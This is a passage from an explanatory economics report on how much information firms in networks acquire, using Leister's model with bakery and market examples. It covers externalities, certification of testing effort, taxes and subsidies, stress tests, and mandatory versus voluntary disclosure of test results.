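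The 2020 article also includes firms that act against their signals. Leister applies the idea to financial analysts, some of whom pay for information about an asset so that they can take positions that differ from their competitors'. These examples are all theoretical, with cost functions chosen for illustration, so they show that such behaviour can be rational but not how common it is.

### Partners who mainly want to match

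In the supply chain, well-informed partners lead a firm to test more. *Information Acquisition and Use by Networked Players*, by David Myatt and Chris Wallace, also uses Bonacich's measure of centrality, but its central players learn less in total.

Some sources in the model are clearer than others. Different players get more similar signals from a clear source, so those signals are more public. Central players take fewer signals from the relatively clear sources but rely more on the relatively public signals when they decide what to do. Both can be true because players decide separately how many signals to take and how much weight to give each one.

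The choice of sources is probably not the only reason for the difference from Leister's result. Myatt and Wallace's players want to act in line with the unknown fact and also close to what others do (or far from it, in some versions of the game). The café owner and the baker had a problem of this kind when they were choosing their opening hours. Suppose she puts a weight of w on matching him and 1 − w on opening when customers arrive. The more she cares about matching, the less she cares about the fact itself. With a single source of information each, her multiplier is

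A = 1 − w + w·e₂β₂,

where e₂ and β₂ are the baker's quality and responsiveness. If he behaves like an isolated firm, e₂β₂ is 0.5. Her research is then worth 90% as much as an isolated firm's when w is 0.1, 56% when w is 0.5 and only 30% when w is 0.9.

In Leister's payoff, by contrast, a firm with a partner keeps its full interest in ω and the link adds a separate term, so A = 1 + s·e₂β₂. In both models, the café owner's research is worth more to her when the baker knows more. But when she becomes more dependent on him, her research becomes more valuable in Leister's model, through a stronger positive link, and less valuable in the matching problem, through a greater weight on the baker.

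If she can choose among sources, she has a further reason to learn less about when customers will arrive. A forecast in a local newspaper that she and the baker both read may be a good guide to when he will open, even if it predicts customers' arrival poorly. Even the forecast's errors help her match his opening time, as long as he relies on it too.

Which model fits depends on what the partners need from each other. When the café owner plans a menu around the baker's loaf, she needs customers to like the loaf, and if they do, she earns more when he bakes more of it. Leister's payoff suits that case. A screw manufacturer, by contrast, mainly needs its threads to fit its customers' nuts, so the more it depends on those customers, the less reason it has to find out which thread would be best.

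## Which firms invest too much in information, and which too little?

The mill considers only its own profit when it decides how much to learn about the demand for rye. But if it learns more, the baker can get more flour when his customers want rye bread, and the bread company faces more competition when it hoped to sell the most. A single owner of all three firms would take both effects into account. Leister compares each firm's choice with this owner's choice, the joint optimum. The owner sets and announces the quality of every firm's signal, but each firm still decides how to act on its own signal.

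In equilibrium, a firm has already balanced its own gain from testing against the cost, so if it tests too much or too little, the reason must be an effect it leaves out. One such effect is the *externality*, the effect of the firm's information on other firms' payoffs, which it ignores because it doesn't receive those payoffs. The other is the *strategic value*, which is what the firm itself would gain from better information if other firms could see how much it had tested and adjusted to it. The firm cannot pursue this gain because other firms cannot see its testing.

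### How large the two effects are

Take two firms again, and let s be the effect of the first on the second. The second firm's gain from its research, before the cost, is β₂²/2. With a weak link, β₁ is close to e₁, so the second firm's responsiveness is about

β₂ = e₂ + s·e₂·e₁².

The first firm's quality appears squared because it matters twice. When it rises, the second firm can guess the first firm's signal more accurately, and the first firm also follows that signal more strongly. A small rise in e₁ therefore raises β₂ at the rate 2se₁e₂, and the second firm's gain grows β₂ times as fast. If both firms are near the isolated level e, this comes to 2e³s. For a firm with several neighbours, the externality is about

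2e³ × (sum of the firm's effects on others).

With the cost function e⁴/2, 2e³ is 0.707 at the isolated level. A firm with an effect of +0.1 on one partner therefore ignores a gain to that partner of about 0.071 per unit of quality, a tenth of its own gain at that point.

This sum counts a firm's effects on others, whereas how much the firm tests depends on the sum of their effects on it. If the large mill has an effect of 0.002 on each of its hundred small bakers, the externality is about 0.14 per unit of quality, or a fifth of the mill's own gain, yet the mill tests no more than an isolated firm would.

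The strategic value depends on links in both directions. Suppose the first firm could show that it had raised its quality. The second firm's responsiveness would then change at the rate 2e² times the first firm's effect on it. The first firm would gain or lose e³ times the second firm's effect on it for each unit of that change. Multiplying the two and adding up over all neighbours gives

2e⁵ × (sum of the products of mutual links).

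If the two links between a pair are equal, their product is a square, so it is positive for both competitors and partners. If a bakery could prove how thoroughly it had tested its loaf, a competitor across the street would become more cautious, because good news from the competitor's tasters would be a more reliable sign of heavy competition. A partner, such as the café next door, would become bolder for the same reason, and both reactions would help the bakery.

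A single link of +0.1 or −0.1 has a strategic value of only about 0.0035 per unit of quality, a twentieth the size of its externality. But strategic values add up even when links have opposite signs and their externalities cancel. The mill in the supply chain has an effect of +0.1 on the baker and −0.1 on the bread company, so its externality is zero by this rule, but its strategic value is about 0.007. According to Leister, Hauk and Hurkens had already found that secrecy makes firms learn too little in an ordinary Cournot market.

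Both formulas apply when links are weak. The externality then usually dominates, and its sign shows whether the firm tests too little or too much.

### Firms that affect each other equally

When links are symmetric, a firm helps its neighbours exactly as much as they help it, so the sum of its links, S, determines both its own reason to test more and the benefit of its testing to others. The previous section showed that links add about 2e³S to the firm's marginal gain from quality. The externality adds another 2e³S for the joint owner, who therefore has about twice as much reason as the firm to move away from the isolated level. When links are weak, firms make only half the adjustment that would be best for them jointly, whatever the cost function.

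The two-firm example allows an exact check. If both firms have quality e, each has a responsiveness of e/(1 − se²). The owner chooses e to maximise β²/2 − e⁴/2, which leads to the condition

1 + se² = 2e²(1 − se²)³.

| Link s | Equilibrium quality | Joint optimum | Tests in equilibrium (v = 4) | Tests at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.676 | 0.650 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 4 | 4 |
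| +0.1 | 0.749 | 0.807 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

Partners test more than an isolated firm and competitors test less, but neither group adjusts enough. Partners move 42% of the way from the isolated firm's level of testing to the joint optimum, and competitors move 54%, so partners still test too little and competitors too much. Profits are much closer to the joint optimum than testing levels are. At that optimum, each partner would earn about 2% more from research, after its cost, than in equilibrium, and each competitor would earn less than 1% more.

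In a larger network, some firms may test too little while others test too much. In the supply chain, a joint owner would raise the quality of the mill and the baker, already the best-informed firms, from 0.719 to about 0.761, and cut the bread company's from 0.633 to about 0.527. This would widen the gap between them from 0.09 to 0.23. Leister describes the equilibrium qualities as bunched. He proves that when links are weak and symmetric, a firm whose links add up to more than another's learns more, and the owner would also raise its quality by more (or cut it by less).

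The mill and the baker test too little, even though the first-order rule implies that their testing has no externality. The mill's extra knowledge helps the baker more than it hurts the bread company. This is because the baker follows his own signal more strongly, so he has more at stake when the mill responds to news.

Leister's slides give a more extreme example of a network with this shape. With links of −1/3 to the competitor and +0.1 between the partners, the competitor does some research in equilibrium but would do none at the joint optimum.

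Job markets may have the same structure. In an example from the job-market paper, a few recruiters and many applicants want to know how good an employer is. Applicants compete mainly with each other, and each recruiter gains from having more applicants to place. The recruiters do too little research because they ignore how much it helps applicants, while the applicants do too much because each ignores the harm to the others.

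### When one firm's gain is another's loss

With antisymmetric links, the externality has the opposite sign from the firm's own reason to adjust. The better the market stall knows when to expand, the more it hurts the handbag brand. With links of size 0.1, the stall chooses an information quality of 0.737 and the brand chooses 0.667. A joint owner would choose about 0.704 for both, almost the isolated level, so from the owner's point of view the stall invests too much in information and the brand too little.

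The strategic value is now negative because the product of the two links is negative. If the stall could see that the brand had done a lot of research, it would respond more boldly to good news about handbags, which would hurt the brand. If the brand could see that the stall was well informed, it would hold back more when demand looked high, and the stall would lose some of the benefit of a busy brand. Each would prefer to seem less informed than it was, or to "play dumb", as Leister puts it.

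Leister summarises both patterns with a *neutral player*, a firm that has neighbours but responds to its signal exactly as an isolated firm would, because the influences on it cancel out. In a symmetric network, firms that respond more strongly than the neutral player test too little, and firms that respond less strongly, but still in the direction of their signals, tend to test too much. In an antisymmetric network, the pattern is reversed. The neutral player is only an approximate dividing line, because in a symmetric network the strategic value means that even the neutral player would do slightly better by testing more.

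When a network is neither symmetric nor antisymmetric, as many real ones are, it is safer to look directly at whom a firm affects. In the market with eight traders, for example, a trader who buys on good news hurts those with plenty of money and helps those who are short of funds. If only one or two are short of funds, they learn too much, because their purchases mainly crowd out the others. Leister finds that once at least three are short of funds, traders generally learn too little, because their research helps those who need a high price. The same kind of research can therefore go from excessive to insufficient during a financial crisis.

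### Firms that act against their signals

When the food truck owner stocks less on busy days, he helps the stall owners, because they face less competition just when they want to expand. In Leister's symmetric network, he cuts back too little.

As competition grows, he stops buying forecasts when the link to each stall reaches −0.111, slightly later than is jointly optimal. From about −0.145 on, it is jointly optimal for him to buy a forecast again and act against it, but he doesn't start doing so until −0.183.

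In an antisymmetric network, a firm that acts against its signal harms its neighbours on balance, and firms do this too much. When seven traders are short of funds and a lone eighth trades against his signal, the joint optimum is for him to buy no information.

### Effects that the links leave out

Competitors do not always learn too much for their own joint good. In Leister's model, a negative link means both that one firm's expansion gives the other less reason to expand and that it lowers the other's payoff. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) separates these effects by allowing for pure externalities, which change a neighbour's payoff without changing its best action.

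In one of their examples, neighbours collect information and can use what the others find. When one neighbour collects more, the others are better off but have less reason to collect, so their efforts are strategic substitutes, as they are for competitors. Suppose two neighbouring bakers start out knowing nothing, each can use everything the other finds, and each loses half the square of what is still unknown plus half the square of his own effort. In equilibrium, each finds out a third of what there is to know. At the joint optimum, each would find out 40%, so they do too little research, as partners do.

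Differences between firms' actions can also create externalities. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, ask whether people use the information they already have in the way that is best for the group. Complementarity makes people rely more on public information, which makes the group's behaviour more volatile, while substitutability makes them rely more on private information, which makes their actions differ more. Whether either effect is efficient depends on how much the group gains from alignment.

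Colombo, Femminis and Pavan show in *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (2014) that people who use information efficiently may still acquire too much or too little of it. Their model has so many players that no single one affects the average, so information has no strategic value. Suppose that the shops in a large town use their information about customers efficiently, but that widely differing opening hours drive shoppers to the next town. A shop that does more research makes fewer errors of its own, so its hours differ less from everyone else's. This benefits the other shops, but the shop has no reason to count that benefit, so it does too little research. If differing hours helped the other shops instead, for example by spreading out the traffic, it would do too much.

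Discussion slides on the working paper by Szkup (2012) set out this result and two others. The first of the two is that players acquire too little private information if they put too much weight on coordinating with each other, and too much if they put too little weight on it. Leister summarises this the other way round, but the formulas on the slides support Szkup's version. The second is that players who would respond too weakly to the fact even if they knew it exactly also learn too little about it.

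A similar gap appears in financial markets. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2021) studies traders whose signals contain correlated errors. A policy that makes traders place efficient orders when their information is fixed may not lead them to acquire the right amount of information when they can choose how much to acquire.

In Leister's model, firms also use their information inefficiently, because each ignores how its response affects the others. But this makes little difference to how much they should test in the two-firm example. If the owner could also dictate how firms respond to their signals, the best quality would be 0.816 instead of 0.807 for the partners, and 0.652 instead of 0.650 for the competitors.

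### Too much for whom?

The joint optimum leaves out customers and outsiders. Leaving them out can make a big difference for the competitors with a link of −0.1, whose quality of 0.676 is above their joint optimum of 0.650.

At a signal quality of 0.676, the externality is −0.057 per unit of quality and the strategic value is +0.003. A small increase in both firms' quality would therefore reduce their joint profit at a rate of about 0.054 per unit for each firm. If each unit of signal quality also spares outsiders harm worth more than 0.054, the firms test less than is socially optimal, even though they test more than would maximize their joint profit.

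This is a low threshold. At the equilibrium, extra quality costs a firm about 0.618 per unit, so firms test too little even if outsiders gain only 9 cents for every dollar that a firm spends on the last bit of testing. If outsiders gain 0.1 per unit of quality, the socially optimal quality is about 0.696, which is above what the firms choose. If they gain 0.5, it is about 0.827, which takes 8.7 tests instead of the 3.4 that each firm runs.

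The threshold can also be stated as the size of outsiders' stake relative to the firm's. When a firm releases its product to the extent x, the unknown ω adds ωx to its payoff. Suppose it also adds λωx to the payoffs of outsiders, who are better off if the firm releases a good product widely and holds back a bad one. Then the competitors test too little once λ exceeds about 0.044, meaning that outsiders have more than about 4% as much at stake as the firm.

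The gain to customers alone may be enough to cross the threshold. Suppose the two bakeries sell the same bread, and each extra unit lowers the price by 0.1. If they know more about demand, they bake more when many people want bread, which keeps the price down when it matters most to customers. With a straight demand curve, this is worth about 0.11 to customers per unit of quality for each bakery, twice the loss in joint profit. For weak competition of this kind, the customers' gain is always greater than the firms' loss. This result depends on firms competing by choosing how much to produce, and other kinds of competition could give a different answer.

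More testing does not always benefit outsiders. A tobacco company that learns more about demand can open more shops where people smoke most, so a better signal increases the harm to others. In the calculation above, λ would be negative, and the company would test too much relative to the social optimum as well. Even when a test is about danger, it protects outsiders only if the firm cuts back after bad news. If the baker finds traces of nuts in his loaf but loses nothing when a neighbour falls ill, he will bake as many loaves as before, and the neighbour gains nothing from the test.

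## Does certifying the scale of testing correct under-investment?

The baker's competitor cannot see how many tastings he runs, so the baker has no reason to run more to influence the competitor. Certification would give him that reason. Suppose an auditor announces, before either bakery decides how much to bake, that the baker has run twelve tastings, without saying whether anyone liked the loaf. The baker can now gain the strategic value of testing, which is the benefit he gets when other firms adjust to what they know he has done. He still ignores the externality, which is the effect of his testing on other firms' profits, because those profits go to other people.

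In the model, a certificate reveals the firm's signal quality, e, to everyone. A real auditor would therefore have to judge how informative the tests were as well as count them.

### How visible testing changes other firms' behaviour

Once the certificate is public, the other bakery responds more cautiously to good news about the loaf, and the café next door responds more boldly. Either reaction helps the baker and gives him more reason to test.

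*Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets* (Hauk and Hurkens, 2001) compares firms that research demand in secret with firms whose research everyone can see, and finds that the secretive firms learn less. An earlier version (Hauk and Hurkens, 1997) gives an example with two firms that sell the same good, where demand has a variance of 144. Each firm can pay to find out whether demand is high or low, and the first has already done so. If the second firm finds out in secret, it earns 9 more than it would in ignorance. If the first firm can see that the second has found out, the first reacts less strongly to demand, and the second earns 16 more than in ignorance.

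If the research costs 12 and is secret, there is an equilibrium in which only one firm is informed. If the research is visible, the uninformed firm would rather pay for it too, so both end up informed.

### The two-firm example with certificates

In the two-firm example with a link of s in each direction, solving the equations for both firms' responsiveness gives

β₁ = e₁(1 + se₂²) / (1 − s²e₁²e₂²).

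A firm that tests in secret takes the other firm's responsiveness as given. A certified firm knows that the other's responsiveness will change with e₁, which is why e₁ also appears in the denominator. If both firms have quality e, certification multiplies the marginal gain from testing by

(1 + k) / (1 − k), where k = s²e⁴.

Since s is squared, the factor is above 1 for both partners and competitors. For links of 0.1 it is only slightly above 1, at about 1.006 for partners and 1.004 for competitors.

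| | Partners (s = +0.1) | Competitors (s = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, secret testing | 0.7492 | 0.6762 |
| Quality, certified testing | 0.7519 | 0.6775 |
| Quality, joint optimum | 0.8075 | 0.6503 |
| Tests, secret (v = 4) | 5.12 | 3.37 |
| Tests, certified | 5.20 | 3.39 |
| Tests, joint optimum | 7.50 | 2.93 |

Without certification, partners test less than is best for them jointly. Certification moves their quality less than 5% of the way to the joint optimum, and increases their testing as much as a subsidy of 0.6% of their testing costs would. Competitors already test more than is best for them jointly, and certification makes them test slightly more. Competitors' profits from research fall by less than 0.1%, while partners' rise by about 0.2%.

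For competitors whose products can harm outsiders, the extra testing may still be an improvement, but the more outsiders have at stake, the less of the gap to the social optimum certification closes. If outsiders gain 0.1 for each unit of a firm's quality, the social optimum is about 0.696, and certification moves the competitors about 7% of the way there. If outsiders gain 0.5, the social optimum is about 0.827, and certification moves them less than 1% of the way.

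### When certification has a larger effect

The effect is small because the strategic value of a weak, symmetric link is about e²s times its externality. If e² is 0.5 and the link s is 0.1, the strategic value is about 5% of the externality.

The ratio of strategic value to externality depends on the size of each link rather than on the number of links. If a firm's links add up to 0.4, the strategic value is about 20% of the externality with a single partner, 5% with four equally important partners and 0.5% with forty. Hauk and Hurkens find a similar pattern in markets that grow along with the number of firms. As such a market grows, a visible firm influences more competitors, but its influence on each one shrinks so fast that its total influence also tends to zero.

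The effect can be substantial when only two firms sell the same good. In Hauk and Hurkens's model, suppose that each unit sold lowers the price by 1, production is free, demand has a variance of 1 and each test costs 0.0025. In this report's terms, the link between the firms is −0.5. With v = 4, the model gives the following numbers of tests per firm.

| Outcome | Tests per firm |
|---|---|
| Best for the two firms jointly | 6.9 |
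| Secret research | 10.7 |
| Best for firms and customers together | 12.1 |
| Visible research | 12.8 |

Making the scale of testing visible raises testing by a fifth. The firms were already testing more than was best for their own profits, so their profits from research fall by about 4%. Customers gain because better informed firms produce more when demand is high. When customers' gains are counted along with profits, the firms go from testing too little to testing slightly too much, and the combined total rises slightly.

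Hauk and Hurkens show that such reversals can happen over a range of costs. They conclude that a regulator who wrongly assumed that the firms could see each other's research might tax research that deserved a subsidy.

Competitors might not volunteer for certification. Each firm would like to announce its research, because the others would then react less aggressively to their own signals. But when every firm does so, they all earn less, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that meet repeatedly may therefore settle on not announcing their research. This makes voluntary certification less likely among competitors than among partners, who are both better off when both are certified.

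The calculations so far assume that the other firm has finished its own tests when the certificate comes out. Suppose instead that only the baker is certified, and early enough for the café owner to change how much she tests. The café owner will then learn more as well as follow her signal more boldly. With the cost function e⁴/2, this triples the strategic value, and the baker chooses a quality of 0.757 instead of 0.749, still far below the joint optimum of 0.807.

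In the published version of Leister's model, firms respond to the publicity to influence both what others learn and how they use it. Leister finds that firms with more links, positive or negative, respond more strongly.

### Whom to certify

A regulator can avoid some of the harm by certifying only some firms. Leister proposes certifying only firms that respond to their signals more strongly than an isolated firm would and firms that act against their signals.

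In the supply chain with links of 0.1, the isolated level is 0.707. The mill and the baker each have a responsiveness of 0.731, so the rule selects them and leaves out the bread company, whose responsiveness is 0.566.

| | Mill and baker, quality | Bread company, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody certified | 0.719 | 0.633 |
| All three certified | 0.723 | 0.635 |
| Only mill and baker certified | 0.723 | 0.632 |
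| Joint optimum | 0.761 | 0.527 |

If the regulator certifies all three firms, the bread company tests more, although it was already testing too much by the joint standard. If the regulator certifies only the mill and the baker, the bread company faces better informed competitors and has no one to impress with its own testing, so it tests a little less. All three firms then move slightly in the right direction.

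The food truck's owner qualifies when he stocks less on busy days. If the stall owners can see that he has a good forecast, they are surer that he will hold back when the crowd is big, so they expand more. Holding back then becomes even more profitable for him, and he buys a better forecast. In his symmetric network he was buying less information than was best for the group, so certification helps.

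Leister calls the rule conservative because it leaves out some firms slightly below the isolated level. These firms also test too little, since the strategic value itself counts towards the joint optimum. A regulator with precise knowledge of the network could include them, but Leister acknowledges that this knowledge may be hard to get. Without data on how strongly firms respond to their information, a regulator would have to estimate every link. It would also need to know the cost of information to work out the isolated level.

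### Firms that want to look ignorant

When links are antisymmetric, firms prefer to seem less informed than they are. If the handbag brand could see all of the market stall's research, the stall would cut the quality of that research from 0.737 to about 0.735. Leister's rule selects the stall for certification, and the cut would move quality toward the joint optimum of about 0.704.

A certificate can show that a firm has done at least a certain amount of testing, but not that it will do no more. The stall could do more research after the auditor leaves. The brand would therefore expect the stall to go back to 0.737 and would ignore the certificate, so the stall would have no reason to hold back.

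Bakeries with symmetric links don't have this problem. Once a bakery has its certificate, it might wish it had spent less on tastings, but it can't get the money back. A single certificate is therefore enough for them, whereas the stall would need continuous monitoring, which Leister mentions as a possibility where feasible.

Being able to prove that you are uninformed can be very valuable. Hauk and Hurkens use a game by Levine and Ponssard that one can picture as a street market. The organiser can put up a tent, which gives her a payoff of 2 whatever happens. Without a tent, she gets 3 if the baker's menu suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. With a tent, the baker gets 4 if his menu suits the weather and 2 if it doesn't. Without one, he gets 1 or 0. The chance of rain is 60%, and the baker can look up a perfect forecast for free.

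If the organiser knows that he hasn't looked at the forecast, she puts up the tent, he prepares for rain, and his average payoff is 3.2. If she knows that he has looked, she leaves the tent at home and he gets 1. When he can look in secret, he does, because the forecast would help him whatever she did. She expects this and leaves the tent at home, so he gets 1. He would pay for a certificate that he hadn't looked, but it would have to cover the whole time until the market opened.

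### Taxes and subsidies

Certification changes what other firms know, but each firm still responds out of self-interest. Leister also considers having a regulator change the price of testing directly, by subsidising firms whose extra testing benefits the group and taxing firms whose extra testing harms it. If a network contains both kinds of firm, the taxes can pay for the subsidies. Every firm would need a subsidy if the network had only positive links, and every firm would pay a tax if it had only negative ones.

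The two-firm example shows that this policy can be much stronger than certification. A subsidy of about 12% of testing costs would lead the partners to the joint optimum of 0.807, and a tax of about 9% would lead the competitors to 0.650. The subsidy is roughly nineteen times as large as one that would have the same effect as certification. A tax on testing could be the wrong policy for competitors whose products endanger outsiders.

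If a regulator pays the most central firm in a network of partners to learn more, its partners also have more reason to learn. In mixed networks, the same payment discourages the central firm's competitors from testing, which is usually an advantage by the joint standard. Taxing the competitors encourages the central firms to test.

A regulator that subsidises testing has to know how much testing a firm has done, so it needs much the same audit as certification does. Pavan and colleagues find that such an audit can be valuable even when no firm is large enough to influence the others. In the January 2026 version of their paper, a very large number of traders first buy information about an asset and then submit schedules of how much they would buy at each price.

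The traders make two mistakes from the group's point of view. They ignore that a stronger response to their own information would make the price more informative for everyone, and this pushes them to respond too weakly. They also ignore that errors in their information move the price and lead other traders to hold the wrong amounts, and this pushes them to respond too strongly. Either mistake can be larger. If the amount of information is fixed, a suitable tax or subsidy on trades can correct the net error.

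That policy generally fails once traders can choose how much information to buy, because they rely on the same sources and share their errors. Except in special cases, no policy based only on prices and how much each trader buys can produce both the right trades and the right amount of research. If the authorities can verify research spending, they can solve the problem by adding a separate tax or subsidy on it.

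Publishing each trader's research would achieve nothing by itself in this market, because no trader affects the price enough for others to care. Verification is useful because it makes the second tax or subsidy possible. If verification is impossible, the authorities can instead make the tax on trades depend on total trading volume. A simple percentage tax on every transaction performs poorly and can leave the market worse off than no tax.

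### Stress tests in a financial crisis

Leister's own proposal for certification concerns banks and other traders in a crisis. It builds on the example with eight traders, in which those short of funds want others to buy and the rest do not. Each link has size 0.1, and each test costs 0.0025 if v = 4.

In normal times, when every trader has plenty of money, all links are negative and symmetric. Certification would then encourage more research by traders who already do too much. A trader short of funds among richer ones would have mostly antisymmetric links and would prefer to look ignorant. Leister therefore doubts that certification could work in normal times.

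In a severe crisis, most links connect traders who are both short of funds. Each benefits when the others are well informed, because they can then hold on to a good asset together instead of selling it in a panic. They do too little research, and they would like to be seen doing more. Leister suggests that supervisors use stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a bad shock, to identify the banks that are short of funds, and then certify how much research those banks do. Banks that expected this would have a reason to do more research beforehand.

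In the extreme case where all eight traders are short of funds, Leister's equations give 81 tests per trader when testing is secret, 97 when it is certified and about 205 at the joint optimum. The effect is much larger than in the two-firm example because each trader's links add up to 0.7 and every reaction sets off further reactions.

The effect of certification would be larger still if the same total influence were concentrated in fewer links. If each trader dealt with a single partner through a link of 0.7, certification would raise the number of tests from 81 to 142, and the joint optimum would still be 205. This agrees with Leister's view that the policy works best in over-the-counter markets, where traders deal directly with a few important counterparties. However, links of 0.7 are very strong, and nobody has measured whether real traders affect each other that much in a crisis.

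### When publicity does harm

Transparency can also mean publishing facts about the world, which makes some networks worse off. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2026) analyses people who want their actions to match both an unknown fact and their neighbours' actions. Bob and Carol care mostly about matching each other. Ann cares mostly about matching the fact but also wants to stay close to Bob, who ignores her.

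Suppose a public body makes a vague announcement about the fact. In one of Murayama's numerical cases, Bob and Carol put a weight of 95% on matching each other, Ann puts 20% on matching Bob, and everyone's private information is 19 times as precise as the announcement. Someone who cared only about the fact would give the announcement a weight of 5%. Bob gives it about 51%, because he knows that Carol has heard it too. Ann must then choose between following the fact and following Bob, who has moved away from it. As a result, her expected loss rises by about a third.

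Bob and Carol benefit, so the announcement reduces total welfare only if enough people are in Ann's position, which with these numbers means at least seven. Murayama calls this a core-periphery network, with a small, tightly connected core and many others who follow it. The announcement cannot reduce total welfare if everyone puts the same total weight on matching others, or if the two people in every pair care equally about matching each other.

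This result is a reason for caution about publishing findings, but it doesn't directly apply to certifying effort. A certificate that the baker has run twelve tastings doesn't include what they found about the loaf, so the café owner and the other bakery cannot give those findings too much weight.

Certifying effort can itself do harm, however, when partners mainly want to match each other. The baker and the café owner, for example, each lost the square of the gap between their chosen opening hour and a target that gave 90% weight to the other's hour and 10% to the customers' arrival time. Suppose the arrival time has a variance of 1, both have an e² of 0.5 and the baker considers raising his to 0.6. If he did so in secret, his expected loss would fall by about 0.0033. If the café owner can see the improvement, she relies more on her own signal and becomes harder to match, so his expected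 loss falls by less than 0.0002.

In this two-person problem, visible research is worth less than secret research however much weight the two put on matching each other, so certification would lead them to test less. The partners in Leister's model, by contrast, test more when others can see their testing, because they gain from each other's expansion and lose nothing when the other's plans vary. A regulator would need to know which kind of partnership it faced before expecting certification to increase testing.

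## What changes when test results can be hidden, or used by rivals?

An auditor's certificate shows that the baker ran twelve tastings, but not what the tasters thought. Buyers usually care more about the findings than the effort, and so do competitors who could use the findings instead of running their own test. A firm that expects others to see its findings may test more or less than one that can hide them, even if no competitor's plans affect it.

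### What silence means

Suppose a new toy is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A shop would pay 100 for a batch it knows is safe and nothing for one it knows is unsafe, so it pays 50 if it knows only the odds. The toymaker can find out for certain by running a test. He can prove the result to the shop but can't fake it.

If the shop knows that he has tested and he stays silent, it infers that the result was bad, because he would have shown a good result and collected 100. The shop therefore pays nothing. Economists call this unravelling. When there are many grades of quality, the firm with the best result discloses it, which makes silence look worse, so the firm with the next best result discloses too, and this continues down the grades.

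If the shop can't see whether a toymaker has tested, one who shows no result may simply not have tested. Suppose half of all toymakers test. Out of every four, one has a good result and shows it. Of the three who stay silent, one has a bad result and two haven't tested, one of whom happens to have a safe toy. Only one of the three silent toymakers has a safe toy, so the shop pays 33 for a silent toymaker's batch. The one with the bad result also gets 33, because the shop can't tell him from the two who haven't tested.

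A toymaker who tests gets 100 half the time and the price of a toy with no disclosed test result the other half. This makes the test worth 25 to him if no other toymaker tests, 33 if half of them do and 50 if all of them do. If a test costs 10, they all test.

Now suppose a law requires firms to disclose any test results they have. A toymaker who discloses nothing must be untested, so the shop pays him 50. One who tests gets 100 or nothing, which also averages 50, but he has to pay for the test, so nobody tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

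The law does no harm in this example because the test was a waste. The toy is worth 100 or nothing whether or not anyone finds out in advance, so the test only changes who pays what. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is sold. Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

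The same result holds for the toymaker when the information is useful. Suppose an unsafe batch does harm worth 60, so an untested batch is worth 20 on average. A test lets everyone avoid the unsafe batches, which raises the average to 50, a gain of 30. If the toymaker must disclose the result, the test is worth 30 to him. If he may stay silent, it is worth between 40 and 50, depending on how many others test, because he can sell an unsafe batch as untested or, if the shop refuses to buy from anyone who is silent, because he needs a test result to sell his safe batches. He would then buy a test that cost 35, even though the total gain is only 30.

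In Shavell's analysis, buyers are different. An oil company might survey a farm before making an offer for it. If the company had to tell the farmer about any oil it found, the price would rise and the survey would not pay for itself. Useful surveys may therefore not get done unless buyers are free to keep silent.

The case for compulsory disclosure by sellers weakens if they know something before they test. In the version where the test is a waste, suppose that half of the toymakers are confident, with an 80% chance of having a safe toy, and half are worried, with a 20% chance. The law requires disclosure, and a test still costs 10. A confident toymaker can expect a price of 80 if he tests and 50 if he doesn't, so he tests. The shop then infers that any untested toymaker is worried and pays him only 20, which makes the test even more valuable to the confident ones. *Disclosure Rules in Contract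 Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome when owners are better informed from the start, as the article argues they are in many real cases.

### When hiding helps buyers

In the example so far, the toymaker collects everything the shop is willing to pay. Most firms leave their customers part of the benefit, so they undervalue a test whose result they must disclose. Being able to hide bad results gives them more reason to test, which can offset this. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse firms that each sell a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it does.

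Suppose 100 people want a toy, and the amounts they would pay for a harmless one are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The toy costs nothing to make, and it is equally likely to be harmless or to do each buyer $60 worth of harm. If buyers know it is harmless, the toymaker charges $50, sells 50 and earns $2,500. If they know it is harmful, he charges $20 and earns $400. If they don't know which it is, they expect $30 worth of harm on average, so he charges $35 and earns $1,225.

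When he has to disclose the result, a test raises his average earnings to $1,450, so it is worth $225 to him. Buyers gain another $112.50, because they can match their purchases to the harm. He therefore won't pay for a test that costs $300, even though it is worth $337.50 to him and the buyers combined.

If a toymaker can hide a bad result, the same test is worth at least $637.50 to him, so he runs it. Every other toymaker does too, so customers infer that a toymaker who reports no result is hiding a bad one. The table shows the combined gain of a toymaker and his customers, after subtracting the cost of any test.

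| Who can test, and at what cost | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Every toymaker, $300 | $1,875 | $1,838 |
| Half of the toymakers, $300 | $1,800 | $1,838 |
| Every toymaker, $500 | $1,675 | $1,838 |

Under compulsory disclosure, no toymaker tests in any of these cases. Voluntary disclosure is better in the first case. In the second, toymakers with bad results can withhold them and pass for toymakers who couldn't test. Buyers expect $40 of harm from a toy whose maker discloses no results, so too many people buy toys that do $60 of harm. In the third, toymakers pay more for tests than the results are worth to everyone combined.

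Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better in their general model, where the cost of testing varies from firm to firm and some firms therefore never test. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to acquire more.

Strict liability can make it irrelevant whether firms can hide test results. Under this rule, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, even if it was careful. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, since they will be compensated. The firm still has a reason to learn the risk, because it affects what price to charge. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Buyers bear the harm from careful firms' products, so hidden results matter as much as they would without liability. Strict liability solves this only if firms compensate buyers fully,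 which a firm can't do if the harm exceeds its assets.

Competition can also lead a firm to hide good quality, even when disclosing it would cost nothing. Hotz and Xiao (2006) find this in a study of firms whose products differ in several respects and whose customers have different tastes. More information can make customers more willing to switch for a lower price, and the price war that follows leaves the firms worse off. Buyers therefore cannot always infer poor quality from a firm's silence.

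### What certified effort adds

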